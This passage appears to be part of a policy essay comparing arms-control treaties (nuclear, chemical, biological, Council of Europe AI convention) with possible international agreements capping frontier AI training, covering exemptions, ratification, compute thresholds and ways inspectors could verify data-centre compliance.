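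Governments disagree about who makes the final decision. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director-general, has said he will submit Australia's arrangement to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors. China wants all the agency's members to take part.

### Peaceful and protective purposes

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Vaccine developers need dangerous germs, so the same culture can be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another. The convention sets no quantities and has no inspectors, so each government judges its own programme. A Party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where a veto can block an investigation. Russia asked the Council in November 2022 to investigate its claims about American-backed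 laboratories in Ukraine, but only China voted with it.

In 2001 *New York Times* journalists revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs, to learn how well it worked. The US government called the project defensive. Critics replied that the Biological Weapons Convention's exemption for protective purposes covers only germs and toxins, and that a separate clause bans devices designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. A foreign inspector could not have told from the bomblet alone what its makers intended.

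The Chemical Weapons Convention also exempts peaceful and protective purposes, but it limits quantities. A Party may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous group, for research, medicine and protection combined. It may make most of them only at a single small facility, which it must declare to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW inspectors can check a quantity without guessing a government's motives.

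Another exemption in the same convention has no such limit. Parties may use toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control", and the text does not list which ones. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas related to fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding more than 800 hostages. About 130 hostages died, nearly all of them from the gas. Russia treated the operation as law enforcement. The Parties took until December 2021 to decide, by 85 votes to 10 with Russia against, that spraying such drugs is not a permitted form of law enforcement.

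### Extra time for developing countries

Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-depleting substances per person each year. The protocol's secretariat could calculate this from the data that governments reported, so no country decided for itself whether it qualified. Qualifying countries froze their CFC consumption in 1999 and ended it in 2010.

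During the delay, factories in developing countries could lawfully make CFCs for domestic needs, and smugglers sold some of the output in rich countries that had already banned the chemicals. The secretariat could check a country's eligibility for the delay far more easily than customs officers could trace a cylinder of gas.

After rich countries stopped producing CFCs under the Montreal Protocol in 1996, any that still needed some for asthma inhalers had to apply to the other Parties for an exemption. The Parties approved a tonnage for a stated use and year, and could stop approving requests when chemists found a substitute.

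### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties to the treaty must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for example by assessing risks and giving people a way to challenge decisions. Article 3 exempts much of the most consequential work on AI (Council of Europe, 2024).

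The exemptions grew during the negotiations. A draft that the Council of Europe (2023) released that December set out rival versions of the clauses still in dispute:

| Subject | Proposals in December 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Three of four versions covered only "essential" security interests | A Party need not apply the treaty to anything "related to" protecting its security interests |
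| National defence | AI systems "used for purposes pertaining to national defence" fall outside | All "matters relating to national defence" fall outside |
| Research | One proposal kept research inside the treaty; others exempted it unless testing could affect rights | Exempt until the system is available for use, unless testing could affect rights |
| Private companies | One version covered them like public bodies; another asked only for "appropriate steps" | Each Party chooses how to deal with them |

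The wording on security also softened. Three of the draft's versions exempted security work only "if" a state carried it out in line with international law. The final text exempts this work "with the understanding that" the state does so, which reads more like an expectation than a condition.

The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) narrows the security exemption slightly. The treaty still covers ordinary police work, and it covers dual-use systems, which have both civilian and security uses, to the extent that their operators intend to use them for non-security purposes. Other human rights treaties still apply to the exempt activities. In *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, Babická and Giacomin (2024) object that the treaty exempts the whole field of security in advance, whereas the European Court of Human Rights usually asks whether a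 security measure was necessary and proportionate. They add that technology often begins in the military and later moves to civilian use.

Each Party decides for itself whether an activity concerns its security or defence. It must report to a Conference of the Parties on how it applies the treaty to public bodies and companies, but it need not report what it has left out. Parties settle disputes by negotiation, because the treaty gives no court the power to rule on them.

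For frontier AI, the research exemption matters most. A model in training is not yet available for use, so a developer could train one of any size without coming under the treaty, as long as its tests did not affect anyone's rights. According to the explanatory report, a system developed through exempt research should in principle comply once it is available, including in its design. That rule is reasonable for a hiring tool that discriminates, but it would be of little use against a danger that arose during training.

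The hardest dispute concerned private companies. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based partly on interviews, reports that the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks. The American negotiators tried to limit the treaty to public uses of AI because they had no national AI law to guide them and did not want to get ahead of Congress. *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (Akin Gump, 2024) described a stalemate at a meeting that January. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, and wanted each state to choose whether to opt its companies in.

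The European side had less reason to insist, because the EU's AI Act would regulate companies in Europe whatever the treaty required. Hoxtell found that the Commission and many EU governments valued wide participation more than an ambitious text. The negotiators agreed that each Party could either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies in full or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary under the explanatory report. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, called the separate treatment of companies a "significant loophole".

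Each state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's obligations in full to companies, and the EU will do the same through the AI Act. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures" without naming any. A Party may change its declaration at any time, so it could start with full coverage and later switch to voluntary measures, which a reservation would rarely allow.

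The convention permits only one reservation. A federal state may limit its duties where its constitution leaves a matter to its regions, as long as the convention still binds the central government. For those matters, the central government need only inform the regional authorities of the provisions and encourage them to act. The near-ban on reservations is less strict than it sounds because separate clauses for security, defence, unreleased systems and companies left governments little else to reserve against.

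The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026: the EU and 20 states, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. None of the EU's 27 members had signed separately. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, in Chișinău on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe states, and a wait of at least three months. Even if four more signatories had ratified it on 24 October, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027, so it binds nobody in December 2026.

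Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) gives two explanations for the delay. Parliaments and ministries need time to review a treaty and prepare new laws. Governments may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties, which would start work once the treaty took effect and could gradually build shared expectations of their behavior. Meanwhile, they already have a reputation for supporting the first AI treaty. Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose analysis the article discusses, calls this "expressive hard law", a text in binding form that so far works mainly as a signal.

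All five governments that threatened to stay away have signed, but neither they nor any other state has ratified, so the exemptions do not necessarily explain the lack of ratifications. Still, the drafters gave up coverage to win participation and have so far gained only signatures. Full American participation looks unlikely under an administration that rejects global governance of AI. China took no part in the drafting, and could accede only after the treaty is in force and with the consent of every Party.

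### Treaties with optional parts

Negotiators can divide a treaty into parts and let each state choose which to accept, instead of exempting an activity for everyone. Article 17 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to ratify only part of a treaty if the treaty permits it or the other contracting states agree. Where a treaty offers alternatives, a state must make clear which it accepts.

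The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, consists of a short general text and separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. A state must accept at least two protocols to join, and can add others later. The United States joined in 1995 with two. It accepted a stricter version of the protocol on mines in 1999 and the remaining three protocols in 2009, including the one on incendiary weapons, which American forces had used heavily in Vietnam. Israel also joined in 1995 but has never accepted the incendiary weapons protocol.

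The American case suggests that a government may accept more parts of an agreement after it joins, and that it leaves the parts that constrain it most until last. If an AI agreement had separate protocols on incident reports, testing and a training cap, a state could accept the first two and count as a member while its developers trained models as before. Making the cap compulsory would prevent this, but requiring members to accept any two protocols would not.

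Nuclear inspections also have an optional part. After the discovery of Iraq's hidden weapons programme in 1991, IAEA members agreed on a model text for an Additional Protocol, which each state may accept or refuse. States that accept it must report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of key equipment. They must also let inspectors take environmental samples and visit more places at short notice, normally 24 hours. About 140 states have brought an Additional Protocol into force.

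Brazil, Argentina and Egypt have not accepted the IAEA's optional Additional Protocol. Brazil argues that countries without nuclear weapons have accepted enough obligations while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals, and it wants to protect the design of its centrifuges. The IAEA can draw its broadest conclusion, that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use, only where an Additional Protocol is in force. Elsewhere it can draw that conclusion only about the material the government has declared.

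Exporters have tried to make the protocol less optional. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made accepting it a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology. But the group decides by consensus, and two of its members, Brazil and Argentina, secured an alternative based on the inspection agency they run together. States that refuse an optional part can evidently weaken the pressure to accept it if they have a vote on the rules.

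Companies made a similar choice under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary and not a treaty. The European Commission published it in July 2025 to help developers meet their duties under the AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all three. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, complaining that other parts would harm innovation. Meta signed none, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

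The AI Act still applies to xAI and Meta. They have to show by other means that they meet the duties in the chapters they refused, and the Commission warned that it might ask companies in their position for more information. A state that refused an optional protocol would have no underlying law imposing the same duties. An AI treaty could copy the European arrangement by putting the basic duties in its main text and making only the methods of compliance optional.

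### Signing without ratifying

A government can also sign a treaty without ratifying it. It then has only the interim duty, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The same duty applies to a state that has ratified and is waiting for the treaty to take effect, unless the wait becomes unduly long.

Lawyers disagree about how much this forbids, but it does not oblige a signatory to carry out the treaty. The clearest breach would be an act that made later performance pointless, such as destroying a painting that the treaty obliges the state to return. Rushing to finish a huge training run before a cap took effect might come close to a breach, because nobody can undo the training. But the draft by Scher and colleagues lets existing models stay in use, so the signatory could argue that this covers any model finished before the treaty takes effect.

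A signatory can also end the duty by letter. In May 2002 the United States told the UN that it did not intend to join the International Criminal Court, whose founding treaty it had signed seventeen months earlier.

Some governments have observed treaties that never bound them. President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a limit on long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on ratification, and the Senate never held one. Ronald Reagan had called the treaty fatally flawed, but as president he promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he retired a missile submarine, the USS *Sam Rayburn*, so that a new one would not take the United States over one of the treaty's limits.

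The two countries observed the treaty only in part. It would have required the Soviet Union to cut its roughly 2,500 missile launchers and bombers to 2,250 by the end of 1981, but the Soviet Union did not do so because the treaty was not in force. Reagan also accused it of testing a second new type of land-based missile when the treaty allowed one. In May 1986 he announced that the limits would no longer guide American decisions. That November, after the treaty's planned term had expired, the United States exceeded one of them by equipping another B-52 bomber with cruise missiles.

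The United States and the Soviet Union kept to the limits that required them to give up little, but the Soviet Union ignored the one that would have forced it to scrap weapons. Satellites helped because they let each government count most of the other's missile silos and submarines without inspectors.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a better record. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before it opened for signature in 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, but none of the three had signed. By the end of 2025, no signatory had carried out a confirmed nuclear test explosion after signing.

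The treaty is only part of the reason that the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States, China and France stopped testing. The first three had held their last tests by 1992, and China and France finished theirs in 1996 before signing. All five could maintain their weapons with computer simulations and laboratory experiments, so they gave up less by stopping than a country with an untested design would have. The treaty's monitoring network also made a secret test risky unless it was very small. The network detected North Korea's first explosion, which was smaller than a kiloton. The United States has accused Russia and China of much smaller tests, which are harder to detect, and both deny it.

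Russia ratified the test ban in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023. President Vladimir Putin presented this as matching the United States, which had signed but not ratified. Russia remained a signatory, kept its monitoring stations running and said it would not test unless the United States did. Little changed legally, because the treaty had never been in force and Russia still had a signatory's interim duty. But the withdrawal removed one obstacle to testing and showed how easily a government can take back its consent before a treaty has the ratifications it needs to enter into force. In October 2025 President Trump ordered American tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary then said the tests under discussion involved no nuclear explosions.

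A government can apply an inspection agreement before ratifying it. Iran signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 and allowed the extra inspections until February 2006, when the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council. Iran allowed them again from January 2016 under its nuclear deal with six powers, and stopped in February 2021 after the United States had left the deal and restored sanctions. Inspectors gained several years of access, but each time Iran could end it within days.

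An unratified cap on AI training would probably resemble SALT II more than the test ban. Leading developers are still enlarging their training runs, and doing so is profitable. A government that observed the cap would have to make them stop, and other governments could not confirm from a distance that it had done so.

### The exemptions governments would ask for

Defence ministries would almost certainly seek an exemption for military AI, as they did in the Council of Europe's convention and the EU's AI Act. If a ministry kept 10,000 H100-equivalents outside inspection and ran them at half their maximum speed, they could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in a year, roughly 160 times the training ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The ministry could declare the number of chips without revealing what it did with them, as a state declares its naval fuel under paragraph 14. But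 the chips could switch from analysing satellite images to training a general-purpose model in an afternoon, whereas naval fuel is hard to use for anything else while it is sealed in a reactor. The ministry could then pass a copy of the model to a civilian contractor.

As with a defence reservation, the argument for such an exemption is that the great powers may not join without one. An exemption limited to particular uses, such as navigation or missile defence, would allow much less, but inspectors would need some way to check that the chips were used only for those purposes.

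Universities and companies would ask for a research exemption. Under the Council of Europe's wording, it would exempt the training of every frontier model, because every model is unreleased during training. A company could also keep using a finished model only internally and argue that it was not yet "available for use". Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving all training below 10^22 FLOP unmonitored, whatever its purpose. That allows a good deal of academic work, but it does not help safety researchers who need to study more capable models, unless they can use existing ones.

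Developers who publish their models' weights, and countries that depend on those models, would ask for an open-weight exemption. Their argument is strongest for duties that require control over the model, such as monitoring users, because a developer can't monitor people who run copies on their own machines. Publishing weights also lets outside researchers examine a model and gives countries without large developers something to build on. The EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

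A training cap with the same exemption would allow gpt-oss-120B, at about five times the proposed cap, and Llama 3.1 405B, at about forty times. Any company could exceed the cap by promising to publish the resulting model. Non-parties could then download the model, remove its safeguards and train it further, and no government could recall it.

Small companies would object that they cannot afford the lawyers and auditors that a treaty would require. Lawmakers have accepted this objection for some duties. A 2025 California law, for example, reserves its heaviest requirements for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is a fair guide to whether a company can afford reporting requirements, but a poor guide to what models it can train. A start-up can raise billions of dollars before it sells anything, and DeepSeek had a small staff and modest sales when it trained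 R1 at four times the proposed ceiling.

Small developers could also split the training of a large model between them. If a treaty counted each company's operations separately, one firm could train a model with just under 10^24 FLOP and sell it to a second, which would add nearly as much and sell it to a third. After five firms, the model would have had almost 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, about as much as gpt-oss-120B, and no firm would have exceeded the ceiling.

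## How AI differs from nuclear material

Proposals for limiting AI often borrow from nuclear safeguards, in which inspectors measure a dangerous material and monitor the places that hold it. How much of this approach applies to AI depends on whether outsiders can tell forbidden work from permitted work, and on what else they would learn from inspections.

### Two scales for dual-use technology

Almost every military technology has civilian uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why states have limited warships and nuclear weapons but not drones. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) instead rate technologies on two scales.

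Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell whether a state is using a technology for military or civilian purposes. A warship's guns and armour show that it is military, whereas a deadly microbe looks the same in a weapons laboratory and a vaccine laboratory. Vaynman and Volpe also consider whether states develop and deploy the military and civilian versions differently, and how quickly a state could convert one into the other.

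Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Drones score high because they are cheap and have many uses, while nuclear technology scores low because it is expensive and has only a few uses, however important.

When military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, states need closer inspections to catch a violation. When a technology is in wide use, closer inspections expose more secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of both problems a "dead zone" for arms control. They tested the idea on 24 technologies, five of which changed enough over time to count twice:

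| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites: agreements with few obstacles | Warships, aircraft, tanks: many agreements, checked by spying or by restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear and chemical technology, early biotechnology: agreements with close inspections or a narrow scope | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970, modern biotechnology: no agreement except the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors |

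Ballistic missiles became easier to limit once they could be more easily distinguished from space rockets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles and asked to inspect Soviet space-launch sites as well, because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for weapons and for space launches. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

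By the 1980s, both armed forces and many industries had come to depend on satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

The missile case is ambiguous because the Soviet Union had also caught up in numbers by the 1970s, which gave both sides more reason to stop. The satellite case is better evidence because mistrust alone cannot explain why negotiations failed. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their medium-range missiles but still did not agree on satellites. However, Vaynman and Volpe assigned the ratings themselves, and knowing how each negotiation had ended could have influenced them.

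Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because a military system would look like a civilian one except in its code, and a government that let inspectors read the code might reveal how its other weapons work. They therefore suggest rules on what states do with AI, which others can observe, rather than on what states build. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage was done. Responding late may be tolerable for cyberattacks, but it would be useless against the kind of superintelligence that Scher and colleagues fear.

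### What inspections give away

Inspectors who check a military base for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs enough transparency to catch cheating, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

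After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count.

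Coe and Vaynman's model shows how much monitoring an agreement needs. Leaving out their discount for delay, an agreement can deter secret arming if

value of the agreement × chance that cheating comes to light ≥ chance of success × gain from success − cost of trying

The agreement is worth what the two sides save by avoiding conflict or an arms race, and they could use all of those savings to reward compliance. Cheating is discovered if monitors detect it, or if it succeeds and the new weapon becomes known.

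Suppose a country values the agreement at 10. A secret effort to violate it uses resources worth 1 and has a 10% chance, in any one period, of a success worth 50. The effort is then worth 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 to the country, so deterring it requires at least a 40% chance of discovery. Success would reveal the effort, which accounts for 10 percentage points, and monitors would have to detect a third of the unsuccessful efforts to supply the other 30. If intelligence agencies can detect only a fifth, the agreement needs inspectors. But it will still fail if the inspectors' findings would help the other side so much that it would rather attack than comply.

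If the secret effort instead has a 50% chance of success, it is worth 24, more than the whole agreement, and even certain detection would not deter it. Coe and Vaynman exclude this case by assuming that arming takes many periods, which gives the other side time to respond. That assumption does not fit a large data centre, which could finish a forbidden training run within days. An AI agreement would therefore have to slow cheating down as well as detect it. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want large clusters concentrated in declared facilities, where other governments could disable them.

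### Chips, training and finished models

Vaynman and Volpe treat AI as a single technology, and their data leave out components such as microprocessors. Applying their scales separately to the parts of AI that an agreement might regulate gives more varied results:

| | Distinguishability | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | High as objects, because of their large fast memory and specialised circuits; low in use, because the same chip does many kinds of work | High, though most large stocks are in data centres |
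| Training of frontier models | Moderate: it needs thousands of chips with fast connections, but so does some permitted work | Low for the training itself; high for the data centres in which it takes place |
| Finished models | Low: the same model can find software flaws in order to repair them or to exploit them | Very high |

Training is better suited to an agreement than AI as a whole, partly because a cap could apply to all training, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then have to identify large training runs, but not determine whether they were military or civilian. An exemption for defence would require them to make that distinction. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 avoided the same difficulty by banning every nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, including peaceful ones.

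An agreement can also make activities easier to tell apart. The START I treaty of 1991 kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites for this reason. The draft by Scher and colleagues similarly calls for Parties to avoid housing AI chips with other computers. It would also allow limits on the speed of the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections than running a finished one, so a cluster with slow connections could run models for customers but not train a large one.

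Disclosure is the harder problem, because an inspector who can see what a data centre's chips are doing may also see a company's most valuable models, its customers' data and work for the government.

### Kilograms and operations

The IAEA plans its nuclear inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Under its traditional goals, the agency tries to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. These deadlines roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts.

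Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in 1995 that a skilled designer could make a small bomb with 1 kg of plutonium, and proposed cutting these quantities to about an eighth. Proposed limits on AI training differ far more. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found proposals to start regulating at 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. One proposal calls for reviewing its limit at least once a year, and other researchers suggested doing so every couple of months.

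Chips are in some ways easier to track than nuclear material. Inspectors can count chips one by one and check serial numbers, whereas at a plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Chips also come from very few factories. Scholefield and colleagues cite earlier researchers who called computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

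Inspectors learn less from counting chips than from weighing nuclear material. A broken seal on a container of plutonium shows that someone has opened it, but a chip can be switched to forbidden work without being moved. Inspectors can also wipe a surface and find particles of enriched uranium long after the equipment has gone, but a completed training run leaves no such residue on the chips.

The danger of an AI model is also harder to measure than that of nuclear material. A laboratory can determine how enriched a sample of uranium is. Tests of AI models can find dangerous abilities but cannot prove their absence, and a small change in a test's wording can alter the result. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, as saying that such tests cannot yet certify that a system is safe.

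### How better methods shrink the cluster that matters

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 H100 chips unmonitored. These chips would take about four years to reach the ceiling of 10^24 operations if they ran at half their peak speed in a common 16-bit number format. Scher and colleagues give two years because they assume an 8-bit format, in which the chips are about twice as fast.

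As methods and data improve, the same capability takes less computation. The table shows what it would take, two years later, to match a model that needs 10^24 operations today, using the slower format:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 | 4 years | 770 |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^23 | 5 months | 85 |
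| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 6 weeks | 21 |
| Sixteenfold | 3.9 × 10^21 | 6 days | 3 |

The last column is a rough equivalent of the significant quantity, given a one-month detection deadline. After two years, the significant quantity for plutonium would still be 8 kg, but the AI equivalent would have fallen from 770 chips to 85 or 21 under the middle assumptions. Scher and colleagues think that finding a cluster of 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

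A model trained with 10^24 operations is less dangerous than this comparison may suggest, because anyone can already download models trained with more. If the danger instead begins at 10^26 operations, a developer would now need about 77,000 H100s to train such a model in a month, and intelligence agencies would be very unlikely to miss a site of that size. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the developer would need only about 8,600 H100s in two years, which agencies could probably still find. With sixfold yearly gains, the number would fall to about 2,100, which they might not find.

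Estimates of these gains vary widely. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the required computation halves every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. Their 95% range is 5 to 14 months, or about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The estimate is based on language models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only the initial stage of training.

In December 2025 Aaron Scher of MIRI published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He looked at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given score with the least computation, and included improvements made in later stages of training. He found gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how he combined the results, but warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes. Some of the gain may come from training small models on the output of larger ones, and that part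 would slow down if nobody could build the larger ones.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) gives contrary evidence for small clusters. Its experiments suggest that much of the past gain came from methods that help most in very large training runs, so small models have improved far more slowly than the usual figures imply. If so, the threefold row may already be too pessimistic for a cluster of 16 chips.

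Averages also hide sudden jumps in progress. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another such invention could make a treaty's limits obsolete before the Parties next met to revise them.

If training efficiency improved threefold every year, then after about four years a developer could match a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today using less than 10^22. Under the draft, the developer could lawfully do this without telling anyone. With sixfold yearly gains, it would take about two and a half years to reach this point. The Parties would have to keep lowering the monitoring threshold until it covered ordinary computers, or restrict research, as Scher and colleagues propose.

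### Models that anyone can copy

If someone steals plutonium, its owner has less of it and the accounts may show the loss, but a model can be stolen by copying it, which leaves the original in place. The published weights of gpt-oss-120B take up roughly 60 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick.

Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models, many with public weights, that were above their draft agreement's ceiling on training compute by mid-2025. The draft forbids using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. This limit is a tenth of the ceiling for new models, because a modest amount of extra training can greatly improve a model that is already capable.

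Published models follow closely behind the best private ones. *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (Epoch AI, 2024) put the lag at about a year. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months, using an index that combines many tests. The two estimates use different methods, so they do not prove that the gap narrowed. Both predate the models of 2026.

If governments agree to act only when a private model proves dangerous, they might have between three months and a year before someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. After that, limits on training would no longer keep the capability from anyone with enough chips to run it. Nuclear inspectors have never faced this problem, because anyone with a published bomb design still needs fissile material to build the bomb.

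### What inspectors could establish now

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that the work which data centres declare is permitted and took place as described. They must also check that nobody is doing undeclared work, either in a known data centre or in a hidden one. The paper, which draws on 18 interviews with experts and has not been through peer review, considers only uses of thousands of chips over several months. It describes six largely independent ways, or layers, of checking:

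| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The chip records its own activity for confidential analysis | Some features are already common, but they are not yet secure enough for use between rival states |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined record the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, after more development |
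| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much computing took place, and trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work | As for network taps; the trusted computers also have to be built |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Ready, but of uncertain effect |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready, but of uncertain effect |
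| National intelligence | Each government uses its own agents and surveillance | In use, but hard for third countries to check |

Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a failure in one would not defeat the whole system. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could evade the layers that rely on hardware until much more research and testing is done.

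With present methods, governments could find the largest data centres from their size and electricity use. Inspectors could count the chips at a declared site, seal equipment and confirm that chips were switched off. If the connections between chips were slow, inspectors could have some confidence that a cluster was not training a large model. Governments could not yet prove to a suspicious rival which model a working cluster had trained, or on what data. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, chips whose use inspectors cannot verify must stay off. This rule is crude, but governments could apply it immediately.

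Much of the equipment needed to monitor data centres is already used in the nuclear field. The IAEA runs more than 1,400 cameras and about 400 radiation and other sensors, and has fixed over 23,000 seals to equipment and containers. Cameras in a data centre could show that nobody had added or removed chips, but not what the chips were computing.

Better hardware could ease the conflict between transparency and security. Under the sensor layer, for example, a trusted computer could repeat a sample of a company's training run and tell inspectors only whether the result matched the company's declaration, without showing them the model. Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated in 2024 that ideal secure chip hardware, able to withstand covert attacks by a capable state, would take two to five years to develop. Scher and colleagues saw little progress in the following year. Deploying the hardware would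 take longer, although they think engineers could refit existing chips in one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

Each government would also have to trust hardware that a rival might have helped to make. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could design the security processor together, or each supply their own and have the chip lock itself if the two processors gave different results. International staff would watch the factories and examine a random sample of the finished devices. If they examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of examining at least one from a batch of 1,000 faulty devices (1 − 0.999^1000). Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would probably remain, but their proposal relies on the most powerful models needing far more than that.

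Baker and colleagues warn that inspection systems could also leak secrets, hinder research or concentrate power. They recommend that several governments should have to approve any use of equipment that can both monitor chips and shut them down.

### Other comparisons

The nuclear comparison works best for large training runs, which need scarce equipment from a few suppliers and sites that are hard to hide. A state can do forbidden work in the same building as permitted work, just as a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Governments accepted nuclear inspections despite this problem. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

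Nuclear technology has also become more efficient without making inspections pointless. Centrifuges enrich uranium with about a fiftieth of the electricity that the older method needed, which makes an enrichment plant much easier to hide. But they did not reduce the amount of uranium in a bomb, and the switch to centrifuges took decades.

West Germany was protecting a small industry with few links to the rest of its army or economy. The chemical industry may be a better guide to inspecting data centres, which also belong to private companies with commercial secrets. Chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections before the Chemical Weapons Convention was signed, and governments still agreed on a system that checks thousands of ordinary plants. Wide civilian use therefore does not by itself prevent an agreement. However, Vaynman and Volpe note that chemical weapons had only a narrow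 role in armed forces, so inspectors were unlikely to learn much about other weapons. If armed forces come to use AI in planning, intelligence and most of their weapons, inspections of data centres will be more likely to expose other military secrets.

Finished AI models resemble biological and cyber weapons more than nuclear material. A laboratory can grow a large stock of germs from a tiny sample, and one copy of a model can become a million, so limits on quantity offer little protection. Cyber weapons can also be copied, and no treaty limits those that states may possess. Governments have instead agreed on voluntary rules about behaviour, such as a UN expert group's 2015 statement that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. Similar rules could cover the military use of AI models, but they too would take effect only after someone has acted.

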